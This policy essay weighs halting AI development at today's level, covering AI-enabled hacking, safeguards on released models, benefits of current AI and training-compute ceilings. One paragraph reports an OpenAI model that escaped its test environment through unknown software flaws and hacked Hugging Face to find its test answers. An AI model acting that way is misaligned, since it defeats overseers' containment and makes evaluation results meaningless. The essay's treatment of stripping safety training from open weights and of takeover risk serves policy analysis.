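*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. New software flaws add much to the number of attempts or their chance of success only if attackers did not already have enough flaws to use. Most attackers apparently did. In the first half of 2026 they used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as before, although the number of flaws published had risen sharply. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited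 to AI, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

Companies found many of the new flaws by checking their own software. If a company fixes a flaw before attackers find it, they can use it only against people who don't install the fix. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concludes that, for now, AI is more likely to give defenders the advantage.

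But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. An attacker also has to choose a target, get in, avoid notice and turn the access into money or damage, which takes skilled labour. AI that can do this work supplies something much scarcer than a list of flaws. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) collects published reports of attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. It lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out attack work itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The site counts only attacks that somebody noticed and reported, and more people are now looking, so the true increase may be smaller.

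Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the same shift. Google's researchers identified, for the first time, attackers who had automated everything from finding a flaw to using it, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, a Spanish-language summary. Attacks through flaws unknown to the software's makers rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, then jumped to 22 in August. Automated attacks are still fairly easy to detect because the tools favour speed over stealth, though Google expects them to become stealthier as models improve.

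Counts of flaws also leave out how much damage each one does. VulnCheck saw the first attempt to attack a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after flaws in it appeared in a public database. French investigators had found controllers of the same make among the equipment that saboteurs compromised at about 700 supermarkets, in an operation that France attributes to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck sees no connection between the attempted attack and the sabotage. A flaw in such a device counts the same in the register as one that nobody will ever use, so the low share of exploited flaws is weak evidence that harm will stay low.

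### Safeguards and access

How much of AI's hacking ability reaches criminals depends on who can use which model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different restrictions. Fable is open to everyone. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block most biology research and high-risk hacking requests, such as writing code that exploits a flaw. An older model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. The older model can be much less capable. On the ExploitBench hacking test, Opus 4.8 scored 40% and Mythos 5, an earlier Mythos model, scored 78%, according to The Decoder.

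A government that held AI at the level of Mythos 5.2 could have a small misuse problem or a large one, depending on how well Anthropic's filters work, how carefully it vets applicants and whether anyone steals the model's weights. The filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic has been loosening them, and Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. The company says the protection is as strong as before.

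OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model in September. The company said that Astra had reached its "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would have access to the strongest of those abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company can tighten controls like these, or cut off a user, at any time during a pause.

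Filters are of little use for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads it can leave them out. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the new model's gain.

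Most of the models' hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which no AI company wants to remove. This makes it less likely that developers could take the dangerous abilities out of a model and keep the rest, a possibility that the dispute between Manheim and the anonymous researcher left open.

The removal may still matter more than a sixth suggests, because the model now fails twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. Anterola and colleagues treat many attacks as chains in which every step has to succeed. If each step of a ten-step attack succeeded as often as the model does on the test, the whole attack would work 37% of the time at the higher score and 12% at the lower one. Attackers can often retry a failed step, so the real difference is probably smaller.

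### What a pause cannot take back

Nobody can recall K3.1 Pro now that people have downloaded it. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their model by giving each way of releasing an AI system a multiplier for the harm it allows. The multiplier is 1 for public access through a company's own service and lower for access limited to vetted users. It can be more than 1 for open weights, because people can copy them, remove the safety training and build the model into automated attack tools. The researchers make clear that the sizes of the multipliers are guesses.

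A pause could stop Moonshot from training a more capable successor, but it could not easily stop people from modifying the copies they already have. Retraining a model to ignore its safety rules takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to create it, so a limit on large training runs would not prevent it. Somebody could also train the model on some of the hacking material that Moonshot left out.

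Each open release therefore adds misuse risk that no later rule on AI development can reverse. Better defences can reduce the harm, and a pause would help software makers improve theirs. Mozilla works with Anthropic on the security of its Firefox browser, and Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round with newer Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. If models stopped improving, software makers could gradually fix most of the bugs that existing models can find.

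Old devices would remain exposed, though. According to NDTV, about 41% of Windows desktop web traffic in India in September came from Windows 10, which now gets security fixes only for users who join an extended programme. Vaccines and other protections against biological threats take much longer to reach people than software updates do.

AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, so anyone may be able to download something as capable as Mythos 5.2 by the summer of 2027. If every developer stopped today, including the open-weight ones, open models would stay at about the level of K3.1 Pro.

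### Is misuse risk levelling off?

Hacking ability is still rising with each generation of models. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 69% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 78%. On a test of rediscovering 1,829 published software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, while Opus 5.5 without its safeguards found 81.3%. Scores bunch up near 100%, which makes progress look slower than it is, so work on real software is more informative. Mozilla found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the bug-finding results of Mythos 5.1, released about two months earlier.

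Harm is rising too, but more slowly, and the figures are less certain. Reports of AI-assisted attacks have more than doubled every year since 2023, while the number of exploited flaws has risen by between 16% and 54%, depending on which list is used. Evidence of an attack often surfaces months later, so the effects of the autumn's models would hardly show yet. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Several signatories sell security services, but the trend in the tests supports their warning.

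Nobody can say with much confidence how much biological misuse the models of 2026 make possible. AI saves a growing amount of expert time, but the feasibility scores remain low, and the best laboratory evidence comes from models more than a year old. These results are consistent with a plateau caused by a shortage of practical skill, but they cannot confirm one.

The hacking evidence counts against the idea that most misuse risk has already arrived. The companies found the weaknesses in internet cryptography with models they had not yet released, so the public does not yet have access to some of the capabilities that create misuse risk at the level of top human experts. A pause today would keep those capabilities from the public if it also stopped companies from releasing the models, whereas a pause that began once models matched top experts would not.

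## Stopping at the level of today's models

A government that wanted to stop AI development now could list the models that exist on a given day, allow those, and forbid companies to train more capable ones. People could keep using Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and building products with them. The government would have to decide what companies may do with their unreleased models, such as the ones OpenAI and Anthropic used to find the weaknesses in internet cryptography. Regulators would also need a way to judge whether a new or retrained model was more capable than those on the list.

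Criminals would keep the abilities that existing models give them and could get more only by learning to use those models better. The case for stopping at this level depends on how much good existing models can still do, and on whether governments could stop later if they waited.

### What existing AI already delivers

In Sweden, health services regularly invite women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard screening or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

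Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers in its group, compared with 73.8% for the usual routine. The false alarm rate was the same, and radiologists did 44% less reading. The evidence is weaker on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which tend to be more aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, but the plausible range ran from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the result was within their limit, though AI may not have reduced these cancers at all.

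The trial began in April 2021 and these results came out in January 2026, so the software is old. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version in the trial with a newer one. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The researchers suggest that the software's accuracy on its own may be near its limit, and that the remaining problem is how best to combine it with radiologists. Hospitals could work on that during a pause. Many Swedish regions have only recently started using AI in screening.

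Hurricane forecasts have improved more quickly. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, on storms from 2023 and 2024, the company's model was as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead, which the company equates with a decade of normal progress. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones by as much as 30%, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

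Human forecasters are still useful. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its forecasts jumped around from one run to the next. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner and more steadily, which matters to officials deciding whether to evacuate an island. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, so specialists have to judge which ones to trust for a given storm.

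The mammogram reader and the weather model are both narrow systems. DeepMind trained its model on global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms, and anyone can download it. A rule against training anything more capable than Fable 5.2 would leave both systems in use and would probably allow better versions of them. They are good evidence that much of AI's benefit would survive a stop, but we can learn little from them about the benefits of the models the stop would target.

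### Slow adoption

The best evidence on general-purpose models comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The data cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

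Developers who had adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as before and saved 180% more sets of changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and get it to users, and AI has sped up those stages much less.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at the next stage is 0.25. This elasticity measures how easily AI output can replace human effort. If it is below 1, more AI output helps less and less, and total output has a ceiling. For illustration, suppose that code and human effort matter equally at some stage and people work no harder than before. Output is then ((x⁻³ + 1) / 2)^(−1/3) times its old level, where x is the amount of code relative to before. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited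 amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications on four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. Many of the extra apps have almost no users. The researchers cannot tell whether these apps are bad or people need time to find them.

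If people are the bottleneck, companies could keep gaining from today's models for years by changing how they review and launch software. A freeze would then sacrifice much less than the coding figures suggest. However, better AI might remove the bottleneck by writing code that needs less checking, or by doing the checking. The study partly supports this, since autocomplete alone raised releases by 10% and the later agents brought the gain to 30%. If AI had been halted at GPT-4's level in 2023, developers would probably have missed a good part of that improvement. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, and AI has advanced furthest in programming, so the figures may not apply to other work.

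Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that AI would still bring an internet-sized change over 20 years if its progress were frozen, partly because adoption is slow. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he also argues that people have barely explored what existing models can do, and that most of the software and businesses they could build around them do not exist yet. Even Plan S, the AI Futures Project's scenario for stopping AI progress as completely as possible, lets companies build data centres to run existing models. Kokotajlo thinks this is about all most people have in mind when they imagine AI progress.

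He gives no calculation behind the 20 years. The app figures are a reason for caution, because more software does not necessarily mean more software that people use. But the internet also disappointed many investors before it changed daily life. His guess is plausible, and if it is right, a freeze at today's level would not return us to life without AI.

### What a freeze would delay

The journalist Kelsey Piper favours slowing down, but in 2023 she described the benefits that delay would postpone. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. If AI could do their work, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies, and a cure for cancer that people would otherwise have found in 2200 might arrive within a few years. Piper's grandparents were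 in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer. She still thought the risk of an irreversible catastrophe was too high.

Medicine may lack other things more than it lacks researchers. Scientists designed the Covid vaccines very quickly, and most of the time after that went to trials, manufacturing and distribution. A supporter of Piper's argument replied that even with such delays, AI that arrived in 2035 might bring a cure forward from 2200 to 2040, and that AI could also help plan factories and find faster ways to test drugs. A harder objection is that many people already die of diseases that doctors can cure, because nobody pays for their treatment. More discoveries would not change that unless they also made treatment much cheaper.

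Suppose AI able to replace scientists would eventually prevent a fifth of all deaths. At 150,000 deaths a day, each year of delay would lead to about 11 million deaths. That is about 0.14% of the world's population, so a year of delay would have to cut the risk of human extinction by 0.14 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of it. This calculation follows Carlsmith's, but with a lower figure for the lives at stake. The required cut seems small, but each further year of delay would have to achieve it again, and in a long freeze people would eventually have little left to learn from existing models.

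The benefits Piper describes come from AI that can replace scientists, which means AI at least as capable as top human experts. Stopping at today's models would give up all of those benefits for as long as the freeze lasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a companion page to his book with Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, replies that "now or never" is a false choice. He argues that people can build superintelligence later, once they know how to do it safely, and that until then doctors can go on developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines with help from narrow AI.

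AI systems for mammography and weather forecasting support the point about narrow AI, though neither comes close to doing a scientist's job. Yudkowsky also suggests that people who will die before superintelligence arrives could have their brains preserved so that later medicine might revive them. This suggestion is the weakest part of the reply. Carlsmith puts the chance of revival well below 50% and notes that Alcor, a leading provider, has not shown that its method preserves the connections between brain cells. Even a 50% chance would at most halve a person's risk of death.

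Yudkowsky also argues that a rushed superintelligence would kill the sick along with everyone else, and that nobody has asked the sick or their families whether they accept that risk. The strength of this argument depends on how likely that outcome is. A dying person who put the risk at 5% might well accept it, though their family might not.

The "false choice" reply also assumes that a pause will end. Opponents point out that safety rules meant to make nuclear power acceptable have held it back for decades in many countries. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. A freeze at today's level therefore needs rules for lifting it if it is to be temporary.

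### The case for stopping as soon as possible

David Krueger, an AI researcher, compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff in fog, and doubts that people will see the cliff in time. The steady trends in AI progress are trends in test scores, which may not measure what matters, and a new method could break those trends. Tests for hacking or biological skills cover only the dangers people have already thought of. Krueger thinks people facing a much smarter AI would be like a chess player facing a grandmaster, who can be sure of losing without knowing how.

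This argument applied equally well in 2023, when the cliff could have been just beyond GPT-4. Companies have since gone far beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe, though Krueger could fairly answer that safety so far doesn't rule out a cliff ahead. But uncertainty alone gives no reason to stop at today's models rather than last year's or next year's, so a case for stopping now also needs some sign that the danger is close.

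In 2026 an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo thinks the model was probably just obsessed with scoring highly. He expects companies will soon give AI systems goals that take months or years, such as raising annual profits, and that the failures will become more ambitious too. If a test environment cannot contain a model with a short-term goal, it is a poor place to test a more capable one.

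Katja Grace, who studies when advanced AI might arrive, argues against waiting until the last possible moment to halt, which some people favor because the best AI would then be available for safety research. She says governments can't stop at the precise second they decide to, and AI would keep improving while they tried. According to Krueger, the US government has to decide to stop, agree on terms with China and then bring in everyone else. A commenter on Grace's argument expects the first round of talks to fail, and a later agreement to take effect two years after the governments sign it.

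On current forecasts, a treaty would come too late to hold AI anywhere near today's level. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI to take over AI research completely was the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November and now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Michael Dickens agrees with Grace, but admits in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) that by the time governments have the support and rules they need, "as soon as possible" may already mean human level. "Stop now" is therefore better advice about when to start work on a treaty than about the level at which the treaty would hold AI.

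A single government could move faster. In mid-2026 the US government restricted some of Anthropic's newest models, and several of Grace's readers took this as evidence that the government could quickly halt the largest American companies and work out the details later. But the restrictions mostly concerned access to finished models, so they did little to prevent loss of control, and they gave outsiders fewer chances to examine the models.

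Krueger objects that a halt by one country lasts only until rivals catch up. Kokotajlo is more hopeful, because he thinks Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. Slowing American companies would then slow Chinese ones too, and the US could regulate at home first and invite China to match it. If he is right, an American freeze would last longer than the current gap between the two countries suggests. But the gap is short, and Chinese companies that had relied on copying would have strong reasons to develop new methods themselves.

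Grace also argues that a first pause makes later ones easier. Some people do not support a pause because they think it is impossible, and a successful example would change their minds. Governments would also have built the machinery for the next one. She contrasts this with the idea that supporters have limited "pausing credit" and should save it for when it matters. That idea is roughly right for a single company, because a pause uses up its lead, but not for an international pause, where there is no lead to use up.

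The pandemic is an awkward precedent for an AI pause. Governments gained experience with lockdowns in 2020, but many people came to resent them, and opponents of such measures are now better organised. Lockdowns kept people at home, though, while a freeze on new models would leave everyone with the AI they already use. What a first pause leaves behind probably matters more than the precedent it sets. If governments train inspectors and agree on ways to check data centres, they can use both again. A voluntary halt of a few months would leave little to reuse, and people would argue about whether it had been necessary.

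### Why a later stop could be harder

Dickens compares stopping now with stopping at human level, which Dickens defines as AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled people. The most obvious difference is that human-level AI would be worth far more, so companies and their lobbyists would fight harder to keep going. But investors already fund AI because they expect it to reach that level, and a freeze today would remove that prospect. Companies may therefore resist an early stop about as fiercely, though with less money. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, far more than AI companies earn now. A commenter on Dickens's post raised the effect of AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, which gives many more people a stake in continued development.

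Dickens's stronger argument is that human-level models would make secret research harder to detect. Kokotajlo reckons that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres, which governments can find. Research now takes teams of specialists, and companies notice when specialists leave. If one person with a human-level model could do the work of such a team, inspectors would have far more places to look. Dickens also expects AI to speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Recent models have improved more in mathematics and programming than in writing or philosophy.

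Companies would also find it hard to judge the risk honestly. A developer that plans to use its lead for last-minute safety work will have to choose between stopping, which brings a certain loss, and continuing, which risks catastrophe. Dickens expects pressure to bias that choice towards continuing. He also doubts that a plan made today would survive once machines could do most jobs, because nobody can predict the politics of that time.

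But the same upheaval could make a later pause easier to win, as Dickens hopes. Dickens notes that Americans already tend to dislike AI and would dislike it much more if it took their jobs, perhaps enough to outweigh the money on the other side. The support would have to come early in the process, though. Kokotajlo warns that people who lose their jobs also lose economic and political power, since governments have less reason to listen to citizens they no longer depend on. Workers have the most influence when AI threatens their jobs but companies still need them, which may be a short period.

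### Safety research with today's AI

The best argument for waiting to pause is Carlsmith's point that more capable AI could do more of the safety research. He thinks this help is essential because the people who work on alignment (giving AI the goals its developers intend) are few and slow. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably not be enough if only people did the research, but a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each as good as a human one and 100 times as fast.

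Krueger thinks the plan to stop later needs too much to go right. Developers must know where the danger starts and stop before they reach it, and nobody must disable the means of stopping in the meantime. If each of these three conditions had an independent 80% chance of being met, the plan would work about half the time. The 80% figure is only illustrative, and the conditions are probably related, since a government that could measure danger well would also find it easier to stop. Still, supporters of a late stop rarely estimate the chance of meeting any of them.

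One problem with an early stop is how long it would need to last. Carlsmith thinks a broad coalition could probably prevent dangerous AI from being built for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but he doubts it could do so for decades, because research into better algorithms is much harder to detect. If he and Kokotajlo are both right, a freeze at today's level would probably break down before people finished the safety work on their own.

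Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the time to make some people smarter, because they do not think people can solve alignment at their present level of intelligence. Carlsmith estimates that methods that work on living brains would take more than a decade, since scientists must develop them, apply them and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Copying human brains into computers might eventually be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. Either route needs a freeze several times longer than the few years Carlsmith thinks achievable.

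A freeze today would not leave safety research to people alone. The models of 2026 are not trustworthy enough to work without supervision, but they can write code, run experiments and read far more than a person can. Carlsmith expects the first years of any pause to be the most valuable, because researchers can deal with the easier problems first. A short freeze now could therefore do a lot of good, and companies could then resume development under stricter rules. A freeze at this level that is meant to last until alignment is solved looks much less promising.

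### Backlash and concentrated power

A successful early pause would look much the same as an unnecessary one. If nothing terrible happened, opponents would say the danger had been imaginary, and the next pause might be harder to get. Carlsmith lists backlash among the ways restraint could do harm without making anyone safer. Grace expects the reverse, because she thinks the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would demand more action once they saw governments act.

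Public opinion is probably more mixed than she suggests, since people who tell pollsters they dislike AI have also kept chatbots near the top of the app charts for years. A freeze that left the chatbots running would avoid the most obvious source of public anger. The early complaints would come from investors and AI companies, who are much better at lobbying than the public.

Carlsmith thinks a pause might also cause democracies to lose their lead in practice, though in principle it can hold every country where it is. Democracies might restrict their own companies more strictly than authoritarian governments do, or a shared safety regime might reveal their methods. An authoritarian state that got far enough ahead could use AI to make its power permanent. Carlsmith criticises people who work on AI safety for ignoring this trade-off.

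A pause can also concentrate power in the hands of whoever enforces it. Within one country this is manageable. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise examine companies' secrets without competing with them. No such neutral body exists between rival countries. If the United States had to show its methods to an international agency with Chinese staff before training its next model, American officials would assume the methods would soon reach Beijing, where a secret project could use them.

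Carlsmith sees no easy solution to this. The leading country could share its methods openly, but it would then lose its lead. Alternatively, a single country or coalition could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else, an outcome he fears even if the coalition is democratic.

A treaty that freezes AI at today's level doesn't need an agency to approve new models, so nobody has to hand over secrets until the countries want to resume development. It might also need less surveillance than a pause at a higher level. Carlsmith says that to be confident no one is secretly improving algorithms, governments would have to watch researchers in a way much more frightening than tracking chips. If Dickens is right that better AI lets smaller groups do the research, every further step in capability would mean watching more people.

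Letting companies race also concentrates power. Kokotajlo fears that one to three of them could do most of the world's work while choosing their AI systems' values in secret. He also fears that whoever controlled the most advanced systems would eventually control armies of robots. Carlsmith accepts that a pause could reduce this danger by giving countries time to build checks on AI companies and governments. He worries most about plans in which one side enforces restraint through AI-powered military dominance. The models of 2026 would be much less useful for this than later ones.

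## Ceilings on training compute

A rule that holds AI at a given level has to take effect before anyone trains the next model, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Several proposals therefore limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A total of 10²⁴ FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

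### How a number stands in for ability

A regulator who wants to keep AI below some level of capability can look at the models already near that level, estimate how many operations it took to train each one, and set the limit below those estimates. This works as long as more computing reliably produces a more capable model, as it did for years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT model used to take roughly 100 times as much computing as the one before.

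Inspectors can also estimate the size of a training run before it starts by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at half their top speed. At that rate, they take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Training compute is only a rough guide to ability, though. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI was short of chips, and researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same computing. Training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 1/100,000 as many operations as training GPT-4, yet AlphaFold far exceeds people at its one task. Comparing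 models by their number of training operations is therefore fair only if they do similar work and date from about the same time.

A regulator also has to decide which operations count toward the limit. *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, counts every operation that contributed to a model. If a company trains a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, the small model's total includes the large model's training. Otherwise a company could build a very capable model with a small final run and stay within the limit.

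### A treaty line at 10²⁴

The lowest limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Yudkowsky and Soares. Its draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, except those its technical body licenses for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data in advance and use only training methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China must also approve the run in writing at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

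This threshold was already below the frontier when the researchers chose it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold.

People could keep using all of those models. Nobody can recall open weights, so the treaty would instead limit further training of any model that predates it to 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The best new model anyone could legally train would therefore be much weaker than the best model from before the treaty. For users, AI would stay at about the level of the strongest models released before the treaty took effect, so the treaty would allow more capable AI than its compute limit suggests.

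The MIRI researchers give several reasons for setting the limit low. Nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low. They also expected training methods to improve between the drafting of the treaty and its start, so that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a better model by then. Finally, they cite arms treaties that set limits below what countries already had, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of large warships.

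Finally, the researchers want to stop before a dangerous model exists, because a limit on training is much easier to check than a limit on use. Once someone has trained a model that can do great harm, inspectors have to watch what people do with it. In August 2025 the researchers thought it was not obvious that people could use existing models to make much progress towards superintelligence, so they considered it enough to monitor training.

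That is no longer a safe assumption. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR studied Anthropic's research from the inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the speed-up. A government that adopted the treaty now would probably also have to restrict how people use the strongest existing models. The researchers had hoped to avoid this because it needs more intrusive inspection.

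### What the treaty would do about misuse

The MIRI researchers mainly want to prevent an AI takeover, but they say a halt would also reduce the danger from misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states. People who do not worry about takeover could therefore support a halt too. The researchers think humanity would probably survive these other disasters, though not a takeover.

They doubt that better defences against misuse would be enough. Some technologies favour the attacker, and they give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders can eventually win, as they might in computer security, AI may learn to attack before they have had time to protect important systems.

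This is a good argument against letting misuse grow, but the treaty would do little about the misuse that existing open models already allow. Someone could legally run sixteen H100s for a week without inspection, which is far more computing than it takes to remove a model's safety training. The 10²³ limit on further training would be more useful against someone trying to teach an old model a large new set of skills.

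The treaty's effect on misuse would depend on its starting date. If it had taken effect in November 2025, when the researchers published it, nobody could have legally trained Claude Mythos Preview, which broke the smallest version of HAWK, or Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are now public. But Mozilla and other software makers would not have had the models that have been finding bugs for them. If a treaty took effect in December 2026, all of these models would stay in use, and it would reduce misuse mainly by preventing their successors.

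### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* gives 10²⁷ FLOP as an example of a training limit, 1,000 times MIRI's line. It also proposes a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running any one AI system, including a system made of several connected models. About 100,000 H100s at half their top speed would reach that limit. If each copy of a model needed ten of those chips (a figure assumed for illustration), 10,000 copies could work together within the limit.

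The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ operations. Within about a year, it would require them to register runs above 10²⁵. AI chipmakers would have to build in a control that stops large clusters from computing unless they regularly receive remote permission. The United States, China and other countries would then set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which could lower the limit as methods improve or raise it if someone proved larger systems were safe.

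The limit on operations is meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre thinks only a very low limit on computing would prevent AGI, so he relies on regulation and legal liability to deal with it. He assesses each system on three properties. Autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks without much human supervision. Generality means doing a wide range of things, including tasks the developer did not train the system for. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. GPT-4 was general but neither autonomous nor intelligent in this sense, AlphaFold is only intelligent, and a self-driving car is only autonomous.

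A system with one of these properties would face light rules, and a system with two would need outside safety audits. The developer of a system with all three would need government approval before training and would have to guarantee before release that the risk of major harm was below a set limit. The developer would also be liable for any harm the system did, even if it had taken reasonable care, and its executives could go to prison for the worst negligence. Aguirre hopes these rules will lead companies to build "Tool AI" instead, meaning systems that lack at least one of the three properties.

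### Would tools deliver nearly all the benefits?

Aguirre argues that tools could give people almost everything they want from AI. He says narrow systems already exceed human ability in several fields using little computing power, and the mammography and hurricane systems support this claim. He also thinks people have barely begun to use existing general models, and cites a guess by the economist Michael Webb that models at GPT-4's level could drive 20 or 30 years of very strong growth. In science, he would give better tools to the millions of existing researchers instead of building artificial ones.

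He also makes an economic argument. Modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues suggests that as AI takes over more parts of people's jobs, productivity and wages rise up to a point. After that, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse, because AI replaces workers completely. If governments stopped AI development before that point, people would get the productivity gains and keep their wages. A ceiling on training compute is a crude way to stop there, though, since AI can do different shares of different jobs.

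Aguirre admits that cures for all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". The size of this loss depends on how quickly medicine can use new ideas. To illustrate with invented figures, if tools made medical research twice as fast and artificial scientists made it ten times as fast, then over 20 years tools would deliver 40 years of progress at today's pace and artificial scientists 200. Tools would provide only a fifth of the benefit. But if clinical trials and manufacturing kept medicine from moving more than 2.5 times as fast as now, artificial scientists would deliver only 50 years of progress, and tools would provide 80% of it. Tools would therefore provide "nearly all" of the benefit only if something other than research holds medicine back.

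The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues gives a rough check for software. Autocomplete, which is plainly a tool, accounted for about a third of the gain in releases, and later agents accounted for the rest. Some of those agents work under close supervision and would count as tools, but a rule against autonomous systems would probably have prevented a good part of the gain.

Many of the benefits beyond the limits carry a risk of misuse, since an AI that could run a whole drug programme on its own could probably run a weapons programme too. A defender of the limits could cite this in their favour, but plenty of systems well below the limits can also be misused. The model that designed new biochemical weapons in 2022 was a small one built to find medicines. An AI's danger as a weapon depends on what it knows and who can use it, which the number of operations used to train it doesn't measure.

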